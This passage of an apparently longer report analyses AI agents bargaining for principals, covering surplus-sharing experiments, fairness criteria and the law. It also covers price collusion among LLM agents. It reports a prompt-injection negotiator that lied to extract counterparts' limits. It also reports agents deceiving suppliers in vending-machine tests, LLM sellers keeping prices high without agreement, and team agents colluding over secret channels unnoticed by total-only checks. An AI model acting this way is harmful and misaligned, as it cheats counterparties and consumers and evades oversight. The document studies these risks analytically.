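| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

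Qwen3-Max got the largest share of any buyer against every seller, but gave up the most of any seller against every buyer. GPT-5.2 was the weakest buyer and about as good a seller as Gemini-3-Pro. On this evidence, a firm that wanted the largest share would use Qwen3-Max to buy and one of the other two to sell.

All three models realised at least 98% of the possible surplus when they bargained with themselves, ignoring delay. Liang and Xu conclude that capability mainly determines how much value agents create, while the company behind the model is a better guide to who captures it. When each model bargained with itself, buyers captured an average across all tiers of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's.

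These differences can change with the bargaining rules. When the researchers let the agents exchange only numerical offers, without messages, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%. The researchers also could not tell which part of a company's training caused the differences, so the next version of a model may bargain quite differently.

TERMS-Bench also suggests that newer or larger models don't always win. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the surplus, compared with 66% for the newer Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 captured 61%, less than the 64% for Gemma-4-31B, a small open model from Google. Agents score higher the more surplus they take, but in a price negotiation, any extra surplus an agent takes within a given deal comes from the counterpart.

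An agent's role may matter too. In the supply-contract experiment, buyers captured slightly more than half the surplus on average, but only the buyer knew the level of demand. The advantage of a role probably depends on the rules of the negotiation and on who knows what.

How patient the researchers told each agent to be affected the division most. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, the buyer got 71% of the surplus. When the factors were reversed, the buyer got 40%. Theory predicts 91% and 13%, so the agents split the surplus more equally than expected. The four factors the researchers examined explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. Much of the remaining variation came from differences between individual models and negotiations.

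A firm might try to exploit this by telling its agent to act more patient than the firm is. In the experiment, the agents knew each other's discount factors, but a real counterparty may not believe the claim. If both firms did this, their agents might also bargain for longer. Negotiations averaged 3.39 rounds when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4.

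None of the five experiments included models released after May 2026. The teammate experiment described earlier did include Claude Opus 5.5, and the frontier models in it usually conceded when the other side pressured them. That experiment measured cooperation within a team, so it is only a rough guide to how such models would bargain for rival principals.

### What the instructions change

The negotiation competition separates a prompt's effect on *value claimed*, which is what an agent gets for its own side, from its effect on *value created*, which is the total for both sides. Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being assertive and focused on one's own interests).

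Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, they also claimed and created more value on average. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents claimed less and did not create significantly more. Their higher averages came from failing to reach a deal less often. For example, an agent that reaches a deal in 80% of negotiations and takes 45% of the surplus in each deal averages 36% across all negotiations, while one that reaches a deal in 60% and takes 55% averages 33%.

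Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they reached but created less in total, so the counterparty must have lost more than the dominant agent's side gained. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal.

The people in the competition wrote their own prompts, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways that helped. The results also come from one old model that often fails to close worthwhile deals. Warmth might matter less for models that nearly always reach agreement.

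Project Deal found no clear benefit from telling an agent to be aggressive. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. With only 69 employees, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so its results do not contradict those of the much larger competition.

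Tone may influence agents even when it shouldn't. In TERMS-Bench, the counterpart's messages had no effect on the prices it offered or accepted. In some versions, their tone gave a genuine clue to how tough the counterpart was, which should have helped the agents. Yet all 13 models captured 1 to 6 percentage points less surplus in those versions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much.

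The prompt that claimed the most value in the competition used *prompt injection*, which means hiding commands in a message so that the other agent obeys them. The agent, called Inject+Voss, got its counterparts to reveal what they would accept, and then pushed for those terms. According to MIT Sloan, its message urged the other agent to "be as honest as possible" about information that the sender supposedly would not see. The other agents rated their experience with Inject+Voss among the worst 4% in the competition. A high score for value claimed can therefore reflect a security weakness in the other agent, but this doesn't settle whether the gain is a safety failure.

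The prompt that won the competition overall relied on careful preparation instead of such a trick. It told the agent to list its goals, set a walk-away price and consider what the other side might want, and it included safeguards to keep this preparation secret. The agent ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left on the other side. An agent can evidently serve its principal well and still leave the counterparty satisfied.

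### Whether people notice a worse deal

Employees in Project Deal did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Employees were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

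An average close to 4 can hide unfair deals, because ratings at opposite ends of the scale cancel out. The survey also asked employees to rank their overall results from the four markets, without telling them which was real. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but a split this uneven could easily arise by chance.

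The stakes were low and the participants were unusual, since they were volunteers from one AI company trading inexpensive belongings with colleagues. Of the 69 participants, 52 finished the survey. People might look more closely at the price of a car or the terms of a lease, but they would still find it hard to judge their agent from a single deal because they would not normally see what a different agent could have got. A marketplace operator can check more easily, since it can compare the prices that users of different models receive for similar goods.

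## Is gaining at a counterparty's expense a safety failure?

In the supply contract, moving from Balanced (50, 50) to Lopsided (95, 15) gives the buyer 45 more and the seller 35 less. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient. The move raises total surplus from 100 to 110, but Balanced ranks higher under the Nash and egalitarian rules.

Whether the buyer gains at the seller's expense depends on the baseline. People who call Lopsided a failure compare it with the deal the seller would have got from an equally strong agent, while those who call it ordinary bargaining compare it with no deal, which would leave the seller 15 worse off than Lopsided does.

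### The case for calling it a failure

A single lopsided contract matters little. The argument for calling gaining at a counterparty's expense a safety failure is that stronger agents keep winning and the same people keep losing without noticing.

There is fairly good evidence that stronger agents get better deals when both models come from the same company, as in Project Deal. When the models come from different companies, general capability predicts the outcome much less well. Someone with the weaker agent would lose roughly $14 in a week of casual trading, assuming Project Deal's price gaps and the real market's rate of about 5.4 deals per person (counting both sides of each deal).

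It matters a great deal whether the same people keep losing. Suppose two firms sign many contracts, each paying 95 to the firm with the stronger agent and 15 to the other. If each firm has the stronger agent half the time, both average 55 per contract, compared with 50 under Balanced terms. A firm does worse than under Balanced terms only if it has the stronger agent in less than about 44% of its contracts. Hicks hoped that people who lost from one change would gain from others. That is plausible if luck decides which firm has the stronger agent, but not if the richer firm gets it.

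Money may well decide who has the better agent. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the term for gaps in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number. They expect most people to get basic agents, while those who pay more get better planning, more reliable performance or many agents working in parallel. Hammond and colleagues add that some newer models perform better when they use more computation on a task, so paying more per use may buy better results. People with few alternatives may also rely on agents more, so a poor agent would harm them more.

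Other trends could narrow the gap. Sharp and colleagues note that running models is getting cheaper, that adding more copies of similar agents brings diminishing returns, and that a "good-enough" agent may handle most everyday tasks. Nobody has yet measured whether these trends outweigh those that widen the gap. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how agent use varies with income and how free and premium agents differ in performance.

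The claim that losers don't notice rests on Project Deal's near-identical fairness ratings, which come from a small study with low stakes. If people can't tell that their agent is costing them money, they have no reason to switch agents, so competition won't correct the problem.

Even if all of this is true, the argument also needs the premise that safety work should prevent such losses. The seller gains 15 from every Lopsided contract, so it gets richer with repetition, though more slowly than it could have. Someone who thinks safety is about preventing people from ending up worse off than before can accept every factual claim and still reject the conclusion.

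### The case for calling it ordinary bargaining

An agent owes loyalty to its principal. A buyer's agent that settled for Balanced when it could have had Lopsided would leave the buyer 45 worse off. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about access to websites. It holds that a delegate only exercises rights its principal already has. By the same reasoning, if a buyer may push for a low price in person, the buyer's agent may do so too.

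This reasoning also limits an agent's loyalty to its principal. A buyer has no right to lie about the size of its orders, and it doesn't gain that right by having an agent negotiate for it.

Asking agents to go easy on counterparties could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will give ordinary people the help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and assistants, including with negotiating terms and challenging unfair charges. A tenant's agent that went easy on a large landlord would deny the tenant some of that help.

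But showing that the buyer's agent did its job loyally doesn't settle whether a marketplace that keeps pairing strong agents with weak ones is working well. A regulator could object to that pattern without blaming any individual agent.

Markets have always divided surplus unequally. A homeowner who must move next week gets a lower price than one who can wait, and few people would call that unsafe. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies tolerate large gaps in access to legal and financial advice. They ask whether AI agents should be held to stricter standards because they act autonomously and at scale, but leave the question open.

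One reason for a stricter standard is that AI negotiators can be copied. A skilled human negotiator can handle only so many deals, and Hammond and colleagues observe that many social processes work only because the number and capability of humans are physically limited. A company can run as many copies of a skilled AI negotiator as it has the computing power to pay for, so an advantage that used to affect a few counterparties could affect all of them.

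The remaining objection is that, without a threshold for harm, the safety label would apply to almost every deal, since few split the surplus exactly in half. Someone must decide how uneven is too uneven, and simple thresholds misclassify some deals. Suppose each side had to receive at least 20% of the surplus. Lopsided would fail, because the seller gets 14%. But a contract that gave the buyer 400 and the seller 60 would also fail, although the seller would prefer it to Balanced. A minimum gain of $20 would avoid that mistake, but it would be trivial in a contract for aircraft and impossible in a $3 sale of ping-pong balls.

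Hammond and colleagues discuss agentic inequality under ethics, not safety. They worry that stronger agents could persuade or exploit weaker ones until "might makes right", possibly in ways that regulation and safety measures would struggle to capture. Their classification doesn't settle whether such exploitation is a safety failure, because they also put the build-up of privacy losses under ethics. In addition, one of their proposed responses to agentic inequality is to build agents that can withstand the strategies of more powerful ones, which is a task for safety engineers.

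Calling such a gain a safety failure does affect who is expected to act. Developers should test for safety failures and fix them before release. An unfair distribution of bargaining power is also a job for governments, which could subsidise access to AI, as Hammond and colleagues suggest.

### Judging how the agent made its gain

Another approach is to ask how an agent got its terms instead of how good they were. In each case below, the buyer's agent gets the Lopsided contract.

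| Means | What the buyer's agent does | Verdict if we judge means |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | It compares six suppliers and makes its offer when the seller has spare capacity. | Acceptable |
| Better information | It knows that demand for the buyer's product is about to rise, and doesn't mention it. | Usually acceptable |
| Exploiting an error | It notices that the seller's agent forgot to include delivery costs, and accepts at once. | Disputed |
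| Deception | It invents a lower offer from another supplier. | Failure |
| Coercion | It threatens to flood the seller's ordering system with fake requests. | Failure |

The payoffs are (95, 15) every time, so a test based only on payoffs must treat all five cases alike, though most people would not. A seller's agreement is normally evidence that the contract is worth signing, even if the buyer's agent bargained skillfully. If the buyer's agent has lied, the seller has agreed to something other than what it is getting. If the agent has made a threat, the seller's agreement shows only that the contract is better than having the threat carried out.

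Errors are harder to judge because the seller misunderstood the terms it agreed to, but the buyer's agent did not cause the misunderstanding. Contract law in many countries offers some protection to a party that made a serious mistake if the other side knew about it. The buyer's agent is not being dishonest if it does not suspect a mistake, but its conduct is harder to defend if it notices that delivery costs are missing and hurries to close the deal.

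Under this approach, the gain made by Inject+Voss, the prompt-injection agent from the negotiation competition, is clearly a safety failure. The agent lied about who would see its opponents' answers, so its gain came from deception as well as from a security weakness.

Rules about means are also easier for an agent to follow. It can avoid lies and threats without knowing the counterparty's payoffs, which it would need to know to aim for an even split.

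But judging agents by the means they use can condemn harmless behaviour. Suppose the used-car buyer's agent says $13,000 is its absolute limit, when the car is worth $14,000 to the buyer. The seller accepts and each side gains $1,000, yet a strict ban on false statements would count this as a failure. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers ordinarily treat such claims as a convention of negotiation, not as statements of material fact. An agent held to a stricter standard could still protect its principal by declining to name a limit.

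Judging agents by the means they use can also miss real losses. Suppose the seller's agent miscalculates its costs and the buyer's agent makes honest offers without suspecting the mistake. The seller can end up with the Losing contract, which leaves it 10 worse off than no deal. The failure is in the seller's own agent, so a test of the buyer's conduct would not find it.

The most difficult case is an agent that bargains honestly and skillfully at scale. Imagine a property company that renews 10,000 leases a year. Each renewal makes the company and the tenant together $1,000 better off than if the tenant moved out. The company's staff used to offer everyone a standard rent, and on average the two sides split this surplus evenly. Now an agent estimates what moving would cost each tenant and, without lying or making threats, asks for a rent that makes the tenant $20 better off staying than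 moving.

The company's gain rises from $5 million to $9.8 million a year, and the tenants' combined gain falls from $5 million to $200,000. Every tenant still does better by renewing than by leaving, and the total is unchanged. The change therefore shows up only in a fairness measure, not in checks of efficiency, individual rationality, total surplus or the agent's conduct in any one negotiation.

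In the company's defence, individual rents might keep some tenants whom a standard rent would have driven out, which would raise total surplus. Tenants could also use agents to find better offers, and Sharp and colleagues expect widely available consumer agents to counter some business tactics in this way. But that protection is weakest for tenants who would find it most expensive to move, and the company's agent charges them the most.

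Someone who wants to judge only the company's means could object to the profiling. This privacy complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain what is wrong. Far fewer people would mind if the company used the same estimates to offer lower rents to people in difficulty. Much of the objection is therefore to how the company divides the surplus.

Rules about how to bargain therefore make sense for a single agent, which sees one conversation at a time. A marketplace operator or regulator that can see thousands of deals also needs to look at outcomes.

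### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. It distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people whose interests Claude should take into account. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but should not represent that party's interests.

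This comes close to judging an agent by the means it uses. It allows a lopsided contract won by skill but rules out inventing a rival offer. It is less clear what consideration for the seller requires when the seller's agent forgets to include its delivery costs. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, so Claude might point out the mistake in one negotiation and stay silent in another. Anthropic also cautions that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

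The constitution also says that Claude can be suspicious of an agent that behaves adversarially, and that it should treat a counterparty's instructions as information rather than commands. An agent that followed this guidance would be harder for something like Inject+Voss to exploit.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which OpenAI has since updated, starts from a chain of command. A model should honour a user's request unless it conflicts with instructions from the developer or OpenAI, or with the document's fundamental rules. Those rules mostly prohibit behaviour, such as breaking the law or contributing to direct physical harm. OpenAI also commits not to let people use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation.

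These limits would prohibit an agent from making illegal threats for its user, but they don't obviously cover the property company's agent, which operates at scale without manipulating anyone in the usual sense.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents in September 2025. Under these principles, an agent should stay within the actions and costs its user has agreed to, much like a consultant working for a client, and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want models to use OpenAI's own view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey. This supports the loyalty argument, because a model that decided for itself how much of a user's bargaining gain to give away would be imposing a view of fairness that the user never chose.

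### What the law covers

Courts have long had ways to deal with one-sided contracts. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code lets a court refuse to enforce a contract for the sale of goods if it was *unconscionable* when the parties made it. Courts usually look for both unreasonably one-sided terms and an unfair process, such as hidden terms or a lack of real choice. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a store's credit contracts let it repossess goods a customer had bought years earlier if she missed payments on a later purchase. The appeals court held that such contracts could be unenforceable and sent the case back to the trial court.

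This doctrine combines means and outcomes. A business that won lopsided terms by skill would probably have little to fear from it, because the seller could have walked away and still made a profit.

A 1993 European Union directive gives consumers additional protection. It treats a term as unfair if the consumer did not individually negotiate it, and it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. But courts generally can't use this test to judge whether a clearly stated price is fair, and many of the losses in the bargaining experiments were worse prices. A business might also argue that a term was individually negotiated because the consumer's agent had haggled over it.

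Both bodies of law examine one contract at a time. Sharp and colleagues argue that existing law is poorly suited to unequal agents because the disadvantage can build up gradually, without a single, clearly defined wrong. For example, a court that reviewed any one of the leases would find that the tenant understood the rent, could have left and was slightly better off for staying.

### Positions in between

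Several proposals count some lopsided deals as failures but not others. The simplest sets a floor on each principal's outcome. If the floor is what each would have with no deal, Losing fails and Lopsided passes. A floor of 20 for each principal would also exclude Lopsided. But if Lopsided were the only deal available, this higher floor would leave the seller with nothing instead of 15.

A floor could instead apply to the quality of people's agents, without anyone having to measure payoffs. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to a capable agent as a matter of justice. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, which are useful to people whatever their aims. A government could offer a public agent or subsidise private ones, though they warn that relying on a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition.

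Such a guarantee would not remove the advantage of having a better agent. Although everyone in Project Deal had an agent that could buy and sell competently, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both were Opus. The two groups of sales had different mixes of goods, so this gap overstates or understates the effect by an unknown amount, but like-for-like comparisons also show an advantage for the better agent.

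Disclosing the quality of agents would help people who don't realise they are losing. Pattison and colleagues also suggest credentials that would let agents deal with others of similar capability. These credentials would protect weak agents from strong ones, but not from their own mistakes, such as the loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu's weakest models signed with copies of themselves.

A single quality rating could also be misleading. Among Liang and Xu's top models, Qwen3-Max was the best buyer and the worst seller, so a useful rating would have to cover specific tasks. Public ratings might also help strong agents find weak ones to bargain with, unless the weaker side could refuse.

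The last option is to limit repeated or one-sided capture of the surplus without restricting individual deals. For example, a marketplace could investigate any company whose counterparties together received less than 10% of the surplus over a year. The property company would fail this test, since its tenants receive 2%. Two firms that took turns getting most of the surplus from their deals with each other would pass, as would a buyer who took nearly all of it in just one of its deals.

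This limit fits the argument from repetition best, because it applies only when losses accumulate. But 10% is arbitrary, and a test based on shares of surplus has the flaw described earlier, that a company that creates enormous value for its customers could fail the test while leaving them better off than any rival would. The limit would therefore work better as a reason to investigate than as an automatic ban. Sharp and colleagues suggest using citizens' assemblies and similar methods to find out which gaps in agent capability the public considers acceptable, and these methods could also help set a limit like this one.

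## Outsiders: when a deal that suits both agents harms others

C, the outsider in the supply contract, cannot refuse the Collusive outcome (70, 70, −60), whereas the property company's tenants could at least refuse to renew their leases.

### How the list of parties changes the verdict

The table applies the main criteria to Collusive, first with only the two principals counted and then with C included.

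| Criterion | A and B counted | A, B and C counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto comparison with Balanced | Collusive dominates | Neither dominates |
| Pareto comparison with No deal | Collusive dominates | Neither dominates |
| Total surplus | 140, the highest of the six outcomes | 80, the fourth highest |
| Nash product | 4,900, against 2,500 for Balanced | Negative |
| Lowest payoff (egalitarian rule) | 70, the highest of the six | −60, the lowest of the six |

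Collusive is the best outcome by every measure that ranks all six outcomes, provided C is not counted. Once C is counted, Collusive is no longer a Pareto improvement on No deal, and the egalitarian rule ranks it last.

Total surplus gives C less protection than the egalitarian rule does. Like the Kaldor–Hicks test, it still ranks Collusive above No deal. If C lost less than 20, Collusive would have the highest total of all six outcomes, even with C counted.

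### Why markets keep sellers from cooperating

Most of the failures described so far happened because agents didn't cooperate well enough. Between competing sellers, that failure is what protects the buyers.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a market model that makes this easy to calculate. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. For every 100 potential buyers, seller *i* sells

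*qᵢ* = 100*xᵢ*/(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1), where *xᵢ* = exp(4(2 − *pᵢ*))

and *pᵢ* is its price. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both sellers charge about $1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92. The next table works out what each price means for buyers. *Consumer surplus* is the difference between what the product is worth to buyers and what they pay.

| Per 100 potential buyers | Both charge $1.47 | Both charge $1.92 | Change |
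|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 94.3 | 73.0 | −21.3 |
| Sellers' joint profit | $44.60 | $67.50 | +$22.90 |
| Consumer surplus | $71.50 | $32.70 | −$38.80 |
| Total surplus | $116.10 | $100.20 | −$15.90 |

The higher price takes about $33 from the people who still buy. It also prevents 21 sales that would have been worth about $6 to the buyers and $10 to the sellers. Total surplus falls by only 14%, but consumer surplus falls by more than half.

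For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one the two farmers faced. If both charge $1.92, each earns $33.75. If one cuts its price to $1.66 while its rival stays at $1.92, it earns about $41 and the rival's profit drops to about $20. When both cut their prices to gain this advantage, prices end up near $1.47, which is worse for each seller and much better for their customers. Competition law keeps sellers in this dilemma by prohibiting agreements to keep prices high.

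A test that counts only the sellers therefore rewards the wrong behaviour. On Sourbut and colleagues' measure of collective capability, two error-free sellers score 0 if they charge $1.47 and 1 if they charge $1.92. Agents that developers have trained to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas might also cooperate as sellers in a market, which would raise prices.

Counting the buyers corrects this mistake, but the Pareto criterion still doesn't favour competition. Lowering the price from $1.92 to $1.47 costs the sellers $22.90, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Using the status quo as the baseline therefore protects an existing cartel.

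### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts. This is narrower than Hammond and colleagues' definition.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that simple algorithms can learn to collude in this narrower sense. They used the same market model and *Q-learning*, a method that estimates by trial and error how much profit each action will eventually bring. Each seller's algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous period. It sometimes tried a price at random, less often as time went on, and otherwise picked the price with the highest estimated profit.

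They measured the result by how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers closed:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ)/(*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ),

where *π* is the average profit per firm, *π*ᴺ is the Nash profit and *π*ᴹ is the monopoly profit. Δ was between 70% and 90%, depending on how the algorithms learned. If one seller cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

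There is good evidence that punishment, not poor learning, sustained the high prices. When Calvano and colleagues made the algorithms give much less weight to future profit, which makes punishment a weak deterrent, Δ fell to as little as 16%. Removing the algorithms' memory, so that they couldn't punish anyone, also left only modest gains. But learning took 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting, or about 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour.

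Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, showed it past prices and let it keep notes. They didn't mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

The agents charged more than the competitive price under both sets of instructions the researchers tried. One set repeated that profit was the goal, and its agents earned close to the monopoly profit. The other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales, and its agents charged $1.69 on average. A merchant could choose either wording without meaning to overcharge anyone. Asking the model may not reveal this risk, because GPT-4 said it would not lead a user to collude. When the two firms used different instructions, the firm whose agent had the hint about undercutting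 earned more, so firms have some reason to choose the more competitive wording.

To find out what kept prices up, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by about $0.04 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Avoiding a price war was therefore part of the reason prices stayed up.

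In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The agents' profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and the median price was $1.72. If both sellers charged that price, consumer surplus would be about $49 instead of $71.50.

### When high prices are collusion, and when they last

High prices don't prove that agents are colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents may also charge too much because they misread the market. In a real cartel, the others would respond to a seller that undercuts them by lowering their own prices enough to make its move unprofitable. A record of steady high prices can't show whether that would happen. The two cases need different remedies, because better information about demand could correct a misreading but might help a cartel.

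A small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) shows how easily collusion can be confused with overpricing that hurts sellers too. In three of five markets, both firms' prices settled in a band around the monopoly price. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price, where a joint cut would have helped both buyers and sellers. When the researchers replaced one of the firms in a colluding market with a fresh agent, the newcomer opened near the highest price it had been told customers would pay, and prices rose even though the collusion often ended.

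Collusion also tends to weaken as more sellers compete. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 22% above the competitive level with two agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Prices stayed near the competitive level when language models competed against Q-learning algorithms. Collusion may therefore be less of a risk in a marketplace with many sellers and varied software.

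But having five sellers does not always keep a market competitive. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The four largest firms, which held 95% of the market, produced less than in the Nash equilibrium, and all five firms earned at least their Nash profit. Sellers of several products can also avoid competing by dividing the products among themselves, which an investigator might mistake for ordinary specialisation. The agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) divided products in this way.

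Firms could unintentionally make collusion more stable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that optimising agents' prompts for profit had this effect, and that the collusive behaviour carried over to markets with different demand.

Evidence from agents that run whole businesses is more mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three models did not collude when they ran competing vending machines at the same location, but all three deceived their suppliers. A news article, *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, describes an earlier test in which the agents could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 per drink and then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements. An evaluator who scored only honesty between the agents would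 penalize both models, but customers benefit when sellers break a promise to keep prices high.

### Collusion inside a team

Agents on the same team can also collude. The outsiders are then their other teammates and the people who rely on the team's work. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) tested for this with teams that transferred hospital patients, assigned software tasks or scheduled meetings. In each task, a formula calculates each agent's reward from the agents' choices, and the team's goal is to maximize the total. The researchers can therefore calculate how far a team falls short of the best possible total, a measure similar to welfare regret.

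To see who benefits, they also calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more reward it could have had by changing only its own choice. *Coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the suspected colluders' average regret. A positive number means the colluders missed out on less reward, on average, than their teammates did. Separately, GPT-5.4 reads the agents' messages and rates the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

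In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. They told some pairs to maximise their own joint reward and left the others with their normal instructions.

| Change after adding the secret channel | Normal instructions | Told to favour each other |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
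| Message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude even without instructions to do so. The count of models is weak evidence for this, because if the secret channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise by chance in about half of the models, and it rose in 11 of 19. They also acknowledge that a secret channel lets two agents exchange more messages, which could help them even if they were not trying to collude.

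The hospital task gives stronger evidence about what colluders can do when someone instructs them. Some coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources had orders to benefit themselves without lowering the team's total. The team's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest teams, and the coalition usually did better than its teammates. An evaluator who checked only the total would have missed the collusion. Reading the messages is not enough either, because some agents planned to collude but didn't do it. Nakamura and colleagues found that monitoring the secret channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion.

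### Who belongs on the list

Consumers are the easiest outsiders to include, because a marketplace records who bought what and at what price. Harm to the wider public is harder to see. If C were a town of 6,000 people who each lost 0.01, the total loss would still be 60, but nobody in the town would have much reason to complain or even find out.

Not everyone who loses from a deal has a good claim to have that loss counted. A supplier that loses the contract to B is worse off, but few people think it was entitled to the buyer's business. If an evaluator treated the supplier's loss like C's, ordinary competition would look harmful.

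Future people can't complain or bargain, and how much their interests count depends heavily on the evaluator's discount rate. Suppose C's loss of 60 falls on people 50 years from now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the loss counts as about 5 today, and Collusive has the highest total of the six outcomes. At 1%, it counts as about 36, and Collusive drops to third. Discounting makes sense for money that someone could invest in the meantime, but many philosophers reject it for people's wellbeing.

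Large decisions can also change who is born. Parfit pointed out that people who exist only because of such a decision can hardly claim it left them worse off. A Pareto test compares the same person's payoff in two outcomes, so it can't detect harm to people who exist in only one of them. A long-term energy policy could raise this problem, though a single supply contract is unlikely to.

The agents themselves are the most disputed candidates for inclusion. In the supply contract, they are assumed to have nothing at stake, but whether any current AI system has interests is an open question. If some do, leaving them out would repeat the mistake of leaving out C. But including them would give firms a new way to cheat. A firm could run a thousand copies of its agent, or train the agent to care intensely about winning, then claim that fairness requires better terms for its side.

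### Possible repairs

The most direct fix is to count everyone the deal affects. Someone then has to find the outsiders and estimate their losses, and the agents have no reason to help. Counting more people also makes the Pareto criterion less useful, since almost any change hurts at least one of them. Adding up everyone's payoffs still ranks the outcomes, but it lets the principals' gains outweigh the outsiders' losses.

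A no-harm constraint prevents that trade-off by extending individual rationality to outsiders, which rules out Collusive however much A and B would gain. It would also block a deal that gave the principals 1,000 and left C worse off by 1, unless they could compensate C. Since most deals carry a small risk to others, the rule would also need a threshold for how much risk counts as harm.

Choosing a baseline is as difficult for outsiders as it was for the principals. At $1.92, the buyers in the pricing example still get $32.70 of surplus, so they are better off than with no trade, and a constraint that used no trade as the baseline would allow the cartel. To catch it, an evaluator must estimate the competitive price. The constraint must also exclude rival sellers from the outsiders it protects. Otherwise it would preserve the cartel by stopping a seller from cutting its price to $1.66, because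 the cut costs its rival about $14.

Charging A and B for the harm is more flexible. A charge equal to C's whole loss would lead them to choose Balanced, as would having to compensate C. But Collusive gives them 40 more in total than Balanced does, so if a regulator underestimated the loss and charged 30, they would pay and choose Collusive. If the regulator kept the money, C would remain 60 worse off.

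Charges must be larger still when harm often goes undetected. If an authority caught one price cartel in five, it would have to charge more than $114 per 100 potential buyers to cancel the expected gain of $22.90. That charge is about three times what the buyers lose. Even so, it would not deter a merchant that didn't know its agent was colluding.

Competition law avoids some of these calculations by banning price-fixing agreements outright, so a court can find a violation without measuring the harm. This ban works for agents that negotiate a minimum price by email, but it is much harder to apply to agents like those Fish and colleagues studied, which kept prices high without agreeing to anything.

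## Measuring and enforcing the criteria

Most of the criteria depend on agents' payoffs, which agents have good reason to hide. A seller that reveals its minimum price will probably get that price and no more. So neither an evaluator nor a marketplace that enforces fair terms can rely on agents' own reports of what a deal was worth.

### What private payoffs make impossible

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, mentioned earlier, concerns one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each knows its own value for the item but only the probabilities of the other's. The two ranges of possible values overlap, so the item may be worth more to the seller than to the buyer, in which case they should not trade. Under these conditions, no trading scheme can have all four of these properties:

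- It is efficient, so the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.
- It is voluntary, so neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- It is truthful, so neither side can expect to gain by misreporting its value if the other is honest.
- It is budget-balanced, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

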